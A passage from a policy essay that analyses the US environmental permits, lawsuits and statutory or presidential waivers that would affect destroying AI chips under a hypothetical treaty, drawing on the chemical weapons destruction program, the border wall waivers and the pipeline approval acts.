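Without filters, the plant would release about 160 tonnes of dust. Regulators count the benefit of filters only if the operator is legally required to use them, so the operator would probably want a permit that required them. The dust could contain lead, so the permit might also require testing at the stack and monitoring at the fence.

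Existing smelters have air permits, and a modest increase in scrap might not require a new one. A new smelter for chips would take far longer to approve, and the quantity of chips would not justify building it.

Data centers have a different problem. They keep diesel generators for power failures, and federal regulators have customarily assumed that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year. The standard for large emergency engines allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. For a three-megawatt generator, this gives:

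3,000 kW × 500 hours × 6.4 g = 9.6 tonnes, or about 10.6 short tons

A data center with about 24 such generators could therefore count as a major source even if it rarely ran them. Operators often avoid this classification by accepting a limit on running hours.

A site that only stored switched-off chips could avoid most of the permitting difficulty, because it would need power only for lights, alarms and monitoring equipment. The notes at If Anyone Builds It mention checking that gathered chips are switched off. The treaty would also allow owners to keep using their chips remotely, in which case the site would need the power, cooling and generators of an ordinary data center.

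Water permits should be easier to get, partly because shredding is largely a dry process. Building on more than an acre normally requires a stormwater permit, but most projects can use a standard one. A site with wetlands would be the hardest case, because filling more than a small area can require an individual federal permit and months of review.

### Federal land and local rules

A federal agency must get the same state air permits as a private company. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal installations to get them, because Congress had not clearly consented. Congress consented the next year by amending the Clean Air Act. The Clean Water Act and RCRA contain similar provisions.

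Federal law requires agencies to consider local zoning requirements when they construct a building, but a county cannot enforce its zoning against the federal government on federal land. A destruction plant on a military base could therefore avoid a local zoning vote, though it would still need the state's air permit. A private recycler or data center would need the state permit and would also have to comply with county zoning.

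A city can keep a finished shredder from operating even if the state approved its construction. Chicago did this in February 2022, when it refused an operating permit for a metal shredder on its Southeast Side after months of protests by residents, some of whom had gone on hunger strike. That plant was meant mostly for cars and other large scrap and would have handled far more material than a chip program.

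### Who challenges data centers

A 2025 dispute in Memphis suggests what new holding sites would face. The AI company xAI ran gas turbines to power a data center there before it had an air permit for them. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and exempt. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act over pollution near mostly Black neighborhoods. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July, and opponents appealed it to a local air board.

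In Prince William County, Virginia, homeowners challenged the rezoning of about 2,100 acres for a group of data centers called the Digital Gateway. A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing.

The challengers in both cases were nearby residents or organizations acting for them. Neither dispute depended on NEPA, so the 2026 limits on NEPA suits would not have prevented either one. Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* points out that changing NEPA's remedies does not affect claims under other federal statutes or state environmental review laws. An agency that needs to store chips quickly could avoid both kinds of dispute by getting its air permits before running any generators and by using federal land or existing buildings.

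### Applying the injunction test to chips

If opponents sued under a law other than NEPA, the government could probably rely on *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups sued to restrict Navy sonar training off southern California because the sound could harm whales and other marine mammals. They argued that the Navy should have prepared an EIS instead of a shorter assessment. Lower courts ordered the Navy to shut off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

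The Supreme Court lifted that restriction. It held that plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The other factors were the same as in the Tooele case: likely success on the merits, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Even if the sonar did irreparable harm, the Court said, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. The appeals court that covers Utah later held that raising serious questions about the merits was no longer enough, ending an easier standard that had been available in the Tooele case.

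Environmental plaintiffs would have a weak claim of irreparable harm from chip destruction. Their best evidence would probably concern lead or other metals in shredder dust, which filters can capture and inspectors can measure. They could also object that destruction wastes useful equipment, since one of NEPA's stated goals is to "approach the maximum attainable recycling of depletable resources". But that is a broad policy goal, and reusing the chips would defeat the purpose of destroying them.

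The government's side of the balance would also be weaker than the Army's, because stored chips do not leak or explode. Officials would have to argue that delay could put the country in breach of the treaty, encourage other countries to stop destroying their own chips, or give someone time to steal chips or return them to use. *Winter* would help the government, because the Court deferred in that case to senior officers on what national security required.

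This argument would be weaker if the chips were switched off in a guarded building with international inspectors present, because a three-month pause might then cost little beyond the guards' wages. The pause could be serious if the treaty deadline was only weeks away, or if a rival country was waiting to see American chips destroyed before it destroyed its own. The plaintiffs would still probably lose in most cases because the harm they alleged would be so small. The exception would be a site that operated without a required permit, where they could easily prove a violation and the agency could have avoided the problem.

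BAAJA may have made the plaintiffs' task even harder. Under the October bill, those relying on another statute would have to show a "substantial likelihood" of success, which Bookbinder considered more demanding than the existing test.

### Chip owners as environmental plaintiffs

The companies that own the chips would have a much stronger reason to seek delay. H100s rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025, so 100,000 of them running constantly would earn about $4.8 million a day. An environmental lawsuit that kept them running for a few extra weeks could be well worth its legal fees. Congress could remove much of this incentive by requiring owners to switch off the chips before any dispute about their destruction began.

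Chip owners would have trouble using NEPA to challenge the destruction of their chips. Under the zone-of-interests test, a plaintiff's injury must be of a kind the statute was meant to prevent. In *Ashley Creek Phosphate Co. v. Norton* (2005), a mining company complained that the environmental impact statement for a competitor's project had not considered its phosphate deposit as a source. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company could not sue because its interest was purely financial. A chip owner that objected only to losing its chips would probably fail for the same reason.

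A chip owner with an office next to the shredding plant could claim to fear the dust, and a trade group might find a member with such an office. The 2026 law would still require the plaintiff to have raised the issue in its comments and to allege direct harm. Owners could also pay for a lawsuit by neighbors, whose environmental claims would be valid regardless of who funded them. A judge who suspected that an owner was using environmental law to stall could require it to post a large bond to cover the cost of delay, although courts often require only a small bond, or none, from environmental groups.

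State law may make it easier for businesses to sue. In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), bag manufacturers and distributors used California's environmental review law to challenge a city's ban on plastic bags. The California Supreme Court let them sue but decided that the city did not need a full environmental report. Chip owners could try a similar lawsuit if a recycler in California needed a new local permit, which is another reason to use plants that already have their permits.

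Chip owners' most serious claims would be about property, not the environment. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts generally do not stop a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterward, since money can make up for the loss. BAAJA might give owners another argument. According to Bookbinder, the October bill restricted the federal government from changing the permits of private projects or enforcing federal laws against them. A data center with a federal permit might claim that this restriction protected it from an order to give up its chips. A later chip destruction statute could override that protection, but its drafters should name the 2026 law so that owners cannot spend months arguing about which law controls.

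## Waiving environmental law by statute or presidential order

The president can already exempt a federal chip destruction plant from state waste and air permits, one year at a time, but cannot do the same for a private recycler. Congress could go further. It has let a cabinet secretary waive any law that slows the building of border barriers, approved two pipelines by name after courts had blocked them, and exempted some subsidized chip factories from NEPA. No court appears to have struck down any of these measures, so a waiver in a chip destruction statute would probably survive a court challenge too. But the waiver would save little time if existing recyclers did the shredding, because they already have permits.

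### Presidential exemptions for federal plants

RCRA requires federal waste facilities to obey federal, state and local rules. The same section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42* allows the president to exempt an executive agency's facility from such a requirement after finding this to be "in the paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most a year, but the president can renew it by making a new finding. A lack of money does not justify an exemption unless the president asked Congress for the funds and did not get them. Until 2000, presidents had to report their exemptions to Congress every January.

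The Clean Air Act applies the same test to a federal agency's sources of air pollution (U.S. Code, *Control of pollution from Federal facilities*). However, the president cannot exempt those sources from the national standards for new equipment, which cover large diesel generators. An exemption could therefore free a federal shredding plant from its state air permit, but the generators at a federal site for holding chips would still have to meet the emission standard.

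Presidents had these powers throughout the chemical weapons program, but none appears to have used them to exempt an incinerator from its state permit. Presidents have rarely used them at all. One of those uses was in 1980, when President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico where the government planned to house refugees, from RCRA and other environmental laws.

An exemption from one law also does not block claims under other laws. In January 2008, President George W. Bush exempted the Navy's sonar training from a coastal protection law, but a NEPA claim against the training still went to the Supreme Court.

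### The Area 51 lawsuits

The main court test of the RCRA exemption concerned Groom Lake, the secret Air Force site in Nevada often called Area 51. Former workers and a worker's widow sued the Air Force and EPA, claiming that open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them, according to *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1998). The Ninth Circuit ruled on the case in *Kasza v. Browner* (Rymer and Tashima, 1998).

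EPA inspected the site only after the workers sued, and it kept the report secret because the contents were classified. The trial judge held that RCRA had no exception for classified information, so EPA had to publish the report or obtain an exemption. On September 29, 1995, President Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorized people. His order left all other legal requirements in force (Federal Register, 1995).

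The workers argued that the president could exempt a site only from particular provisions of the law, and not from disclosing whatever officials later chose to classify. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a partial exemption served RCRA better than a complete one because the site still had to meet the remaining requirements. It also accepted Clinton's finding that the exemption was in the country's paramount interest, since Congress had left that judgment to the president.

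The suit against the Air Force failed instead because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The government invoked the privilege, and the court found that the case could not go on without the withheld evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal in November 1998. President George W. Bush was still renewing the exemption in September 2003 (Federal Register, 2003).

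*Kasza* is good authority for a narrow exemption, but a president who exempted an entire chip plant from its waste permit would have to rely more on the statute's wording and on Carter's example. The court also left some room for a challenge by mentioning that someone could bring a citizen suit over whether an exemption really was in the paramount interest.

### Pending lawsuits, with and without an exemption

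The Clean Water Act has a similar provision, which President Trump used on April 20, 2026, to exempt Air Force fighter jet training in eastern Oregon for one year. The Oregon Natural Desert Association had sued in 2023 because the jets dropped flares and chaff (material that confuses radar) into waterways without a permit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026), named the pending case. The association dropped its suit in early May, according to the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force's Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026).

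Without an exemption, the government has less control over private suits. The NAACP is suing xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, for running dozens of gas turbines without an air permit in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data center. The state's environmental agency had told the company it did not need permits because the turbines were temporary. In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed (Daly and Condon, 2026, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*).

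Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the act, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP. An agency in charge of chip destruction therefore could not protect a private recycler or data center from such a suit just by telling a court that it supported the work.

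### Exemptions for private plants under the Clean Air Act

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt even a private company's plant from standards for hazardous air pollutants, such as lead and mercury, for up to two years at a time. The president must find that the technology to meet the standard is not available and that the exemption serves national security (Law360, *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture*, 2025).

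No president used this power before 2025. Since then, Trump has exempted more than 180 plants in 38 states and Puerto Rico. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that companies could apply by email and that about 250,000 people live within a mile of the exempted sites. In July 2026, Trump exempted more chemical plants, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026).

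Environmental groups have filed five lawsuits over the exemptions in federal court in Washington. *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, a Just Security article by a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sets out their case. One of its examples is coke ovens, which make fuel for steel production. In October 2025, EPA concluded that the ovens would not face significant immediate problems in meeting their standard, but six weeks later the president found that the technology to meet it was unavailable.

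The government answers that courts may not examine such findings. In a January brief, it argued that the Clean Air Act bars the challenge by groups in Texas, according to *Justice Department Urges Dismissal of Pollution Exemption Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In February, EPA repealed parts of the rule for coal plants, and the government then argued that the suit over those plants was moot, according to *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (Mealey's, 2026). The plaintiffs were still pressing their challenges in August.

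This power would be a poor fit for a chip shredder because dust filters are available, but it could matter for smelting. In October 2025 the president exempted one of the country's two operating copper smelters, which a Just Security article called one of the worst emitters of lead. If a destruction program sent shredded boards to an exempted smelter, people living nearby would have less protection than smelting rules normally provide.

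### Letting an official waive any law

The broadest waiver in US law covers barriers on the border with Mexico. Section 102(c) of a 1996 immigration act, as expanded by the REAL ID Act of 2005, gives the secretary of homeland security "authority to waive all legal requirements" when the secretary, in his or her "sole discretion", thinks a waiver is necessary to build barriers and roads quickly. El Paso County quoted this text in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear its challenge. Secretaries have used the authority to waive state laws as well as federal ones.

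Congress also limited lawsuits against these waivers. The Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Rejects Border Wall Appeal* explains that opponents can bring only constitutional claims, must file them within 60 days and can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which may decline to hear them. The Court has repeatedly declined, including in El Paso's case. Administrations of both parties have used the waiver power. The Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* covers an October 2023 waiver under President Biden.

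The most common constitutional objection is that Congress has given away its own power to make law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give officials a principle to follow when it delegates authority to them, but the Supreme Court last struck down a statute on this ground in 1935. In December 2025, in a case about 41 miles of border wall, a magistrate judge in Arizona found no violation because Congress had clearly set a policy of deterring illegal crossings, according to Bloomberg Law's *DHS Can Waive Environmental Review for Border Wall, Judge Says* (2025). The district judge rejected the challenge in March 2026, according to Mehta's *Ariz. Judge Says Border Wall Waiver Is Not Unconstitutional* (2026).

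The plaintiffs argue that the waiver has no limiting principle. In Bloomberg Law's *Border Wall Case May Send Rare Constitutional Test to High Court*, one of their lawyers, Jean Su, compared it with the law that created the White House environmental council and said "there's nothing" to guide the official in using the border waiver. The statute does leave the choice of laws to waive entirely to the secretary, but the waiver's purpose is narrow, and lower courts have so far thought that sufficient.

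A larger dispute began this year in the Big Bend region of Texas. Two groups sued on April 16, 2026, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Friends of the Ruidosa Church v. Mullin* records. According to an amended complaint from the Center for Biological Diversity (2026), the waivers cover one project area of more than 250 miles and another of 180 miles that includes Big Bend National Park. In a later motion for an emergency halt, the Center for Biological Diversity added three arguments to nondelegation:

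- Congress must speak clearly before an official can decide a question of such importance.
- The president must take care that the laws are carried out, and the waivers do the opposite.
- Setting aside a statute amounts to repealing it, which only Congress can do, by passing a bill and presenting it to the president.

Other plaintiffs have looked for gaps in the waiver. People of La Junta (2026) argued in August that the secretary's notice listed dozens of laws but missed some that protect the park. The Presidio Municipal Development District, which feared damage to its levees, sued under a law on rivers and harbors. Judge Reggie Walton called its concerns "understandable" but refused to halt construction, according to Law&Crime.

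The limits on review also do not cover every claim. In an earlier California case, according to a Lewis & Clark Law School summary, the Ninth Circuit held that the limits did not apply to the claim that the department had no authority to build the barriers. The plaintiffs lost on the merits.

A chip destruction statute modeled on section 102(c) would have to extend the waiver to operation as well as construction. The border waiver is for construction, and a finished wall needs few permits, but most of the rules for a chip shredder apply while it is running.

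### Approving a named project

Congress can also approve one project by name. In 1970 a federal judge stopped the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, partly because the Interior Department had not complied with NEPA. The department then prepared a full EIS, but in February 1973 an appeals court blocked the pipeline because its route was wider than a 1920 leasing law allowed. Congress passed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act that November, after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a Senate tie over its NEPA clause.

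The Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act of 1973 ordered federal officials to issue the pipeline's permits without further review under NEPA. Opponents could sue only on the grounds that the act was invalid or that an official had violated the Constitution or exceeded the act's authority, and they had 60 days to do so. Officials could waive procedural requirements, but the permits had to keep the terms that other laws required. No later suit seems to have stopped the work. Oil began to flow in June 1977, about three and a half years after the act passed, and construction took most of that time.

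The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries natural gas about 300 miles through West Virginia and Virginia. Its owners had planned to finish it in 2018, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for those states, repeatedly threw out its permits. In June 2023 Congress added section 324 to a law raising the federal debt limit. The section ratified the pipeline's federal approvals, gave the Army 21 days to issue any that were missing, and took away the courts' power to review them. It also protected approvals that state agencies issued under federal law. Only the D.C. Circuit could hear a challenge to the section itself.

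Opponents argued that Congress had told the courts how to decide pending cases, which the Constitution does not allow. The Fourth Circuit halted construction on July 10 and 11 while it considered the question. The Supreme Court lifted the halts on July 27 without giving reasons, and the Fourth Circuit dismissed the cases in August. Gas began to flow in June 2024. Both pipelines are still operating.

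In both cases, Congress acted only after federal agencies had studied the project for years, and crews had already built most of the Mountain Valley line. Congress could name existing recyclers in the chip destruction statute itself, but it could not name a new destruction plant until someone had picked a site.

### Exempting chip factories from NEPA

The Building Chips in America Act, which President Biden signed on October 2, 2024, is much narrower. It covers factories that receive federal funding under the 2022 CHIPS Act. The funding does not trigger NEPA if construction began by the end of 2024, if the funding is a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants cover no more than 10 percent of the project's cost. New projects can now qualify only under the last two conditions. No lawsuit appears to have challenged the exemption itself.

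Micron's planned factories near Syracuse, New York, still needed a federal permit to fill wetlands, and a county agency still prepared an impact statement under the state's environmental review law. A similar clause for chip destruction could specify that paying a recycler does not make the recycler's work a major federal action. That would settle whether the payment triggers a federal environmental review, but such a review would probably take a year at most.

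### Recyclers, state permits and state courts

The table applies each kind of waiver to chip destruction.

| Waiver | Private recyclers | State permits | Suits in state court | Litigation it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paramount interest" exemption (RCRA, Clean Air Act) | No | Yes, at federal plants | Stops claims based on the exempted rules; a nuisance claim against a contractor might survive | *Kasza*, which upheld a partial exemption |
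| Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act | Yes | No, except terms that apply the exempted standard | No effect on claims under state law | Five suits |
| Power to waive any law, as at the border | Only if Congress included them | Yes, if the official waived them | Federal courts take over claims about the waiver | Repeated constitutional suits, none successful so far |
| Approval of a named project | Yes; private companies own both pipelines | Only those issued under federal law, as at Mountain Valley | Claims under state law mostly remain | Halts of about two weeks at Mountain Valley |
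| NEPA exemption | Yes | No | No effect | Apparently none |

Only the border model would remove most of the obstacles a private recycler could face, but no US waiver would remove another country's right to refuse a shipment of scrap.

### What a waiver would save

A treaty deadline of only a few months would be the best reason for a waiver, because a new federal shredding plant would need a state air permit that could take several months. The builder usually cannot start construction without it. But current law already lets the president exempt a federal plant, so a new statute would help mainly if existing recyclers could not handle the volume and private companies had to build new plants.

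Supporters of a waiver could also argue that destroying chips poses little environmental risk. A shredder with good filters would release little dust and, unlike a chemical weapons plant, could not release nerve agent. But the permit makes the filters compulsory, so a waiver that removed the permit without otherwise requiring filters would weaken this argument.

The third argument concerns owners who profit from delay. For an owner earning $4.8 million a day from 100,000 H100s, a halt of 17 days, about as long as the longer one at Mountain Valley, would be worth:

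17 × $4.8 million = about $82 million

An owner could therefore gain from a lawsuit that it was almost certain to lose. This applies more to chips than to chemical weapons, which earned their owner nothing. A waiver would remove only the owner's environmental claims. Congress left some route for constitutional challenges in the border law and both pipeline laws, and an owner's best claim is the constitutional one for payment for its property. Making owners switch off their chips before any dispute began would reduce the incentive to sue more than a waiver would.

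### What a waiver would risk

Metal dust is the main physical hazard of destroying chips, and workers would breathe more of it than anyone else. Federal agencies do not always control it well. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that federal prisons had exposed staff and inmates to lead and cadmium while recycling electronics. Much of that danger came from breaking old picture tubes, which contain far more lead than modern chips do. Worker safety law is separate from environmental law, so most kinds of waiver would not affect it, but a power to waive "all legal requirements" could cover it too.

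Neighbors would have more reason to worry about smelters than shredders. Trina Bunger, who lives near a copper smelter in Globe, Arizona, told Olalde that the air there used to be so bad it "would choke you out," but that it had improved as the rules tightened.

Permit tests are also a reason not to waive environmental law completely. At Umatilla, test burns with surrogate chemicals revealed excess metal emissions before the plant handled any nerve agent. The Alaska and Mountain Valley pipelines suggest that Congress can speed up approval and still keep such tests. In 1976 auditors questioned nearly 4,000 welds or their X-ray records on the Alaska line, and in May 2024 a section of the Mountain Valley line burst while crews were testing it with water. A chip shredder needs much less testing. Technicians could sample its exhaust in a few days, so waiving the test would save almost no time.

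A waiver that took away states' permit power could also make them less willing to help the program in other ways. State agencies inspect recyclers, and local fire departments would respond to a battery fire at a shredding plant. A dispute over emergency plans kept the Anniston plant idle, and an exemption from environmental law would not have settled it. The risk of losing state cooperation is probably small for a few shredders in industrial areas and larger for a new smelter or a guarded storage site near homes.

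The risk of new constitutional lawsuits seems a weaker objection. Opponents of the border waiver have sued for almost two decades without a ruling against it, and the 60-day limit keeps the uncertainty short. The Supreme Court could still take one of the current cases and narrow the power. If it did so during a destruction program, plants that had never applied for permits might have to stop and get them. A presidential exemption carries a similar risk every year, because a new president could let it lapse.

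For most chip destruction, the risks of a broad waiver outweigh the few months it might save. A narrow waiver would be easier to defend if a treaty deadline were too short for new plants to get their air permits. The Trans-Alaska act is the best model, because it let officials waive procedural requirements while keeping the substantive terms of the permits. Congress could let a named chip destruction plant open before its state air permit was final, as long as the plant had filters, passed an exhaust test and admitted state inspectors.

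## Faster permitting without a waiver

Congress could get most of the speed of a waiver while keeping environmental law in force. If federal agencies wrote the rules for chip shredding before the work began, a new destruction plant might open only one to three months later than it would under a full waiver, and an existing recycler would lose a month at most. Disabling the chips first would matter more than either approach, because nobody would then have working chips if a permit came late.

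### The 1997 proposal for uniform standards

In February 1997, one of GAO's five suggestions to Congress for changing the chemical weapons program was to standardize environmental requirements, so that every destruction site would face the same tests and conditions. Hinton told a House subcommittee the next month that the Army expected this to make the program more stable. States differed even on whether to list chemical agents as hazardous waste. According to the National Academies, six of the eight stockpile states did, but Alabama and Arkansas did not.

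By then, construction schedules set only 13 months earlier had slipped by four months at Umatilla, six at Anniston, nine at Pine Bluff and ten at Pueblo. Hinton blamed environmental permitting. Uniform rules could not have recovered all of that time, because Congress had barred spending on construction at Pueblo.

The Defense Department favored the idea. GAO took no position, and Hinton expected states, local governments and environmental groups to resist.

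Congress apparently never adopted it, and none of the later amendments to section 1412 appears to set a uniform standard. GAO's follow-up record for Hinton's report marks the suggestions "Closed – Implemented", but the only action it lists is the subcommittee's discussion of them on March 11, 1997. In 1999 Congress did let the plants destroy chemical weapons material from outside the original stockpile, which was close to a suggestion the department had opposed. The U.S. Code allows this only if the state issues a permit.

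Congress had also been strengthening the states' position. A 1998 law on alternatives to incineration, included in the notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2009), let the Defense Department build a pilot plant only if the technology satisfied state as well as federal environmental laws.

EPA also considered making state rules uniform while writing its 1997 rule on when munitions become waste. Lenny Siegel, an environmental advocate who followed the negotiations, writes in *EPA Finalizes the Munitions Rule* (1997) that the proposed rule included an option to stop states from enforcing stricter requirements, and the states defeated that option. The military had argued that differing state rules could hamper its operations, but Siegel did not believe it had given any examples of a state interfering irrationally.

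Supporters of uniform rules for chips could cite California's copper limit as one example. It could make finely milled chips hazardous waste in that state when the same powder would not be hazardous under federal law.

By 2003 the Defense Department was asking Congress for a different change in law, one that would put the Pueblo and Blue Grass depots under the same management as the other sites. Patrick Wakefield, the official who oversaw the program, made the request at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Destruction of the U.S. Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (2004). He mentioned both litigation and permitting at the hearing, but the change he requested was to the depots' management. Congress did not make that change either, and the current statute still gives the two depots a separate manager.

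Uniform standards would probably have saved some months at several plants without changing when the program ended. In May 2000, GAO warned that the last 10 percent of the stockpile might miss the treaty deadline because two states found incineration unacceptable. A common set of tests would not have made it acceptable to them. Congress would have had to take away their power to refuse, which is much closer to a waiver.

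### Six tools for chips

EPA could set a national standard for chip destruction plants, with one limit for dust and lead and one test for whether the residue is hazardous. RCRA lets states set stricter rules, so Congress would have to explicitly forbid them from doing so for these plants. Congress could not order state officials to issue the permits, because the Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress may not compel states to regulate. It could instead let each state choose between applying the federal standard and leaving the permitting to EPA.

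Under a **permit by rule**, a regulator publishes the conditions once, and any plant that meets them has its permit without an individual decision. RCRA already allows this for some public sewage plants that accept hazardous waste, and Texas uses it for many small sources of air pollution. EPA also created a standardized permit in 2005 for plants that store hazardous waste or treat it without heat. That permit would suit shredding, but it mainly covers companies that handle their own waste, so EPA would need to extend it to plants that take chips from many owners.

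**Emergency permits.** Under RCRA, a regulator can issue a permit lasting up to 90 days to address an imminent danger to health or the environment. Stored chips would rarely pose such a danger. Congress could create a similar permit for a treaty deadline, but a 90-day permit would help only a plant that was already built.

**An environmental study done in advance.** An agency could prepare a programmatic EIS, which covers a whole program, and then review only what is unusual about each site. In 2023 Congress let agencies rely on a programmatic EIS for five years, and for longer if they confirm it is still valid. A categorical exclusion would be quicker for shredding in existing buildings. Opponents spent years arguing that the Army's 1988 national EIS, which was also programmatic, was out of date, so an agency should schedule updates from the start.

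**Decision deadlines.** A permitting deadline needs a consequence for missing it. The Clean Water Act gives a state at most a year to certify that a federally licensed project meets its water standards, and a state that takes longer loses the right to decide. Automatically approving a permit when the deadline passes is risky because it may reward an incomplete application or push a hurried regulator to refuse. Transferring the decision to EPA would be better.

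Congress could direct the work to recyclers that already hold permits and let them start while a regulator considered any permit changes they needed. The munitions rule made a similar allowance for some military plants whose permits banned waste from elsewhere. Siegel reports that if these plants applied to change their permits before the rule took effect, they could keep accepting the waste until the regulator decided.

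The table matches each tool to delays in the chemical weapons program.

| Tool | Delay it could have reduced | Delay it would not have reduced |
|---|---|---|
| National standard | Changes to health risk assessments partway through the work | The search for alternatives at Pueblo and Blue Grass |
| Permit by rule | Utah's more than five years on a mobile neutralization unit | The repair of Umatilla's furnaces after they emitted too much metal |
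| Emergency permit | Possibly the wait to treat a few leaking rockets | The years spent building full-scale plants |
| Study done in advance | The three months the Army spent finishing Tooele's own EIS | Equipment failures at Johnston Atoll |
| Decision deadline | Alabama's permit for Anniston, almost nine months late | Anniston's seven idle months during the dispute over emergency plans |
| Existing permitted plants | Construction, which took 46 months at Tooele, if the law and the hazard had allowed it | Opposition in Ohio to Newport's liquid waste |

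A permit by rule might have made matters worse at Umatilla if it had let the plant skip its surrogate burns. A chip plant should therefore still have to pass an exhaust test.

In April 2004, GAO attributed the program's latest delays to incidents during operations, environmental permitting, concerns about emergency preparedness, and unfunded requirements. These tools would mostly have helped with permitting. They suit chip destruction better because shredding is simpler, so permits could make up a larger share of the total wait.

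### Shredding and supervised metal recovery

The destruction method affects how many of these tools a program needs. A shredder would usually need only a small-source air permit, while a new smelter would need a much more demanding one. If a treaty body insisted on smelting whole chips under guard, the government might have to either build a smelter or persuade the operator of one of the few existing ones to admit inspectors.

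Certifying destruction after shredding and then selling the fragments to an existing smelter would avoid that choice if the treaty's annex allowed metal recovery.

### Disabling chips before destroying them

Workers could disable an accelerator in its data center by drilling or punching through the processor and each of the memory stacks beside it. This takes simple equipment and creates little dust.

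Suppose that removing, drilling, photographing and recording one accelerator takes ten minutes. One worker could then process 48 in an eight-hour day, and 300 workers could process a million in:

1,000,000 ÷ (300 × 48) = about 70 working days, or 14 weeks

That is less than the draft treaty's 120-day consolidation period, but it leaves only about three weeks to hire the workers and bring in inspectors.

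Drilling would rarely need a hazardous-waste permit, because the recycling exemptions would usually cover even boards that failed the lead test. An order to destroy chips might not immediately make them waste. According to Siegel, EPA rejected the idea that munitions become waste just because the United States has promised in a treaty to destroy them. But a drilled chip is harder to call a product, so the requirement to recycle 75 percent of stored material each year could begin to apply. Congress could prevent this with a storage rule like the one for munitions.

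Inspectors could probably accept disabling under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, though the text is not entirely clear. The draft allows "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction and requires the same certificate for both. But the same paragraph treats a decommissioned chip as functional until the technical body has arranged certification of its "destruction". The annex could resolve this by creating an interim status for disabled chips. They would stay on the register in sealed containers, with occasional inspections instead of constant guarding, until a plant shredded them.

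The Chemical Weapons Convention used a similar sequence for chemical weapons factories. Members had to shut them down within 90 days and then had up to ten years to destroy them. Scher and colleagues note that countries declared 97 such facilities and that most have been verifiably destroyed.

The method would have to be physical, at least for now. Inspectors could not rely on a software lock, which someone might reverse, or on a cut power connector, which someone could replace. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls that a competent government could not secretly defeat would take two to five years to develop. They think adding controls to existing chips might take one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

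If the treaty collapsed, a country that had permanently disabled its chips by drilling them could not turn them back on, as it could if it had only switched them off. Governments that distrusted each other might therefore prefer to disable their chips in matching stages, perhaps a tenth at a time, and keep the rest switched off under inspection. Disabling also destroys the owner's property at once, so the government would have to be ready to pay sooner.

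### Public involvement and payments to host communities

For an existing recycler in an industrial area, a public notice and one meeting may be enough. A new plant deserves more consultation, and the U.S. Code's provisions for chemical weapons offer a model. They provide for state commissions of nine unpaid members, seven from within 50 miles of a storage site and two who are state officials. A company partly owned by a member cannot win related contracts until five years after the commission ends. The Army or the Defense Department must meet with each commission at least twice a year.

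A chip program could use a smaller version of this if it began before the agency chose a site. It should also include the towns that would receive the scrap, to avoid the kind of opposition Newport's waste met in Ohio.

State cooperation can also save money. In 1997 the Army had identified changes that might cut the program's cost by $673 million, but Hinton testified that it could not make some of the most significant ones without state regulators' approval.

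Host payments are harder to get right. The government's program to prepare communities for a chemical accident was supposed to cost $114 million when it began in 1988. By 1997 the estimate had reached $1.03 billion, yet communities still lacked alarm systems, decontamination units and protective equipment. In 2003, some states were asking for about $88 million more than their approved budgets for the next two years, according to Hinton's testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. Much of the growth came from the program's delays and poor management, so it doesn't show that host payments fail, but it suggests that Congress should set their amount and purpose in advance.

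A fee based on weight would be simple. At $100 a tonne, the servers holding a million accelerators would bring host communities:

16,250 tonnes × $100 = about $1.6 million

That is tiny compared with the cost of the chips, which would have been about $31 billion at 2025 prices. A county might reasonably ask for more, or for a fixed minimum, because a plant that handled only a few thousand chips would pay it almost nothing.

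The statute should pay state regulators separately for their work on the permits. Congress allowed this for the chemical weapons permits, at first for reviewing them and from 1993 for overseeing them too. The money should not depend on whether the state grants the permit, or residents would have reason to doubt the review.

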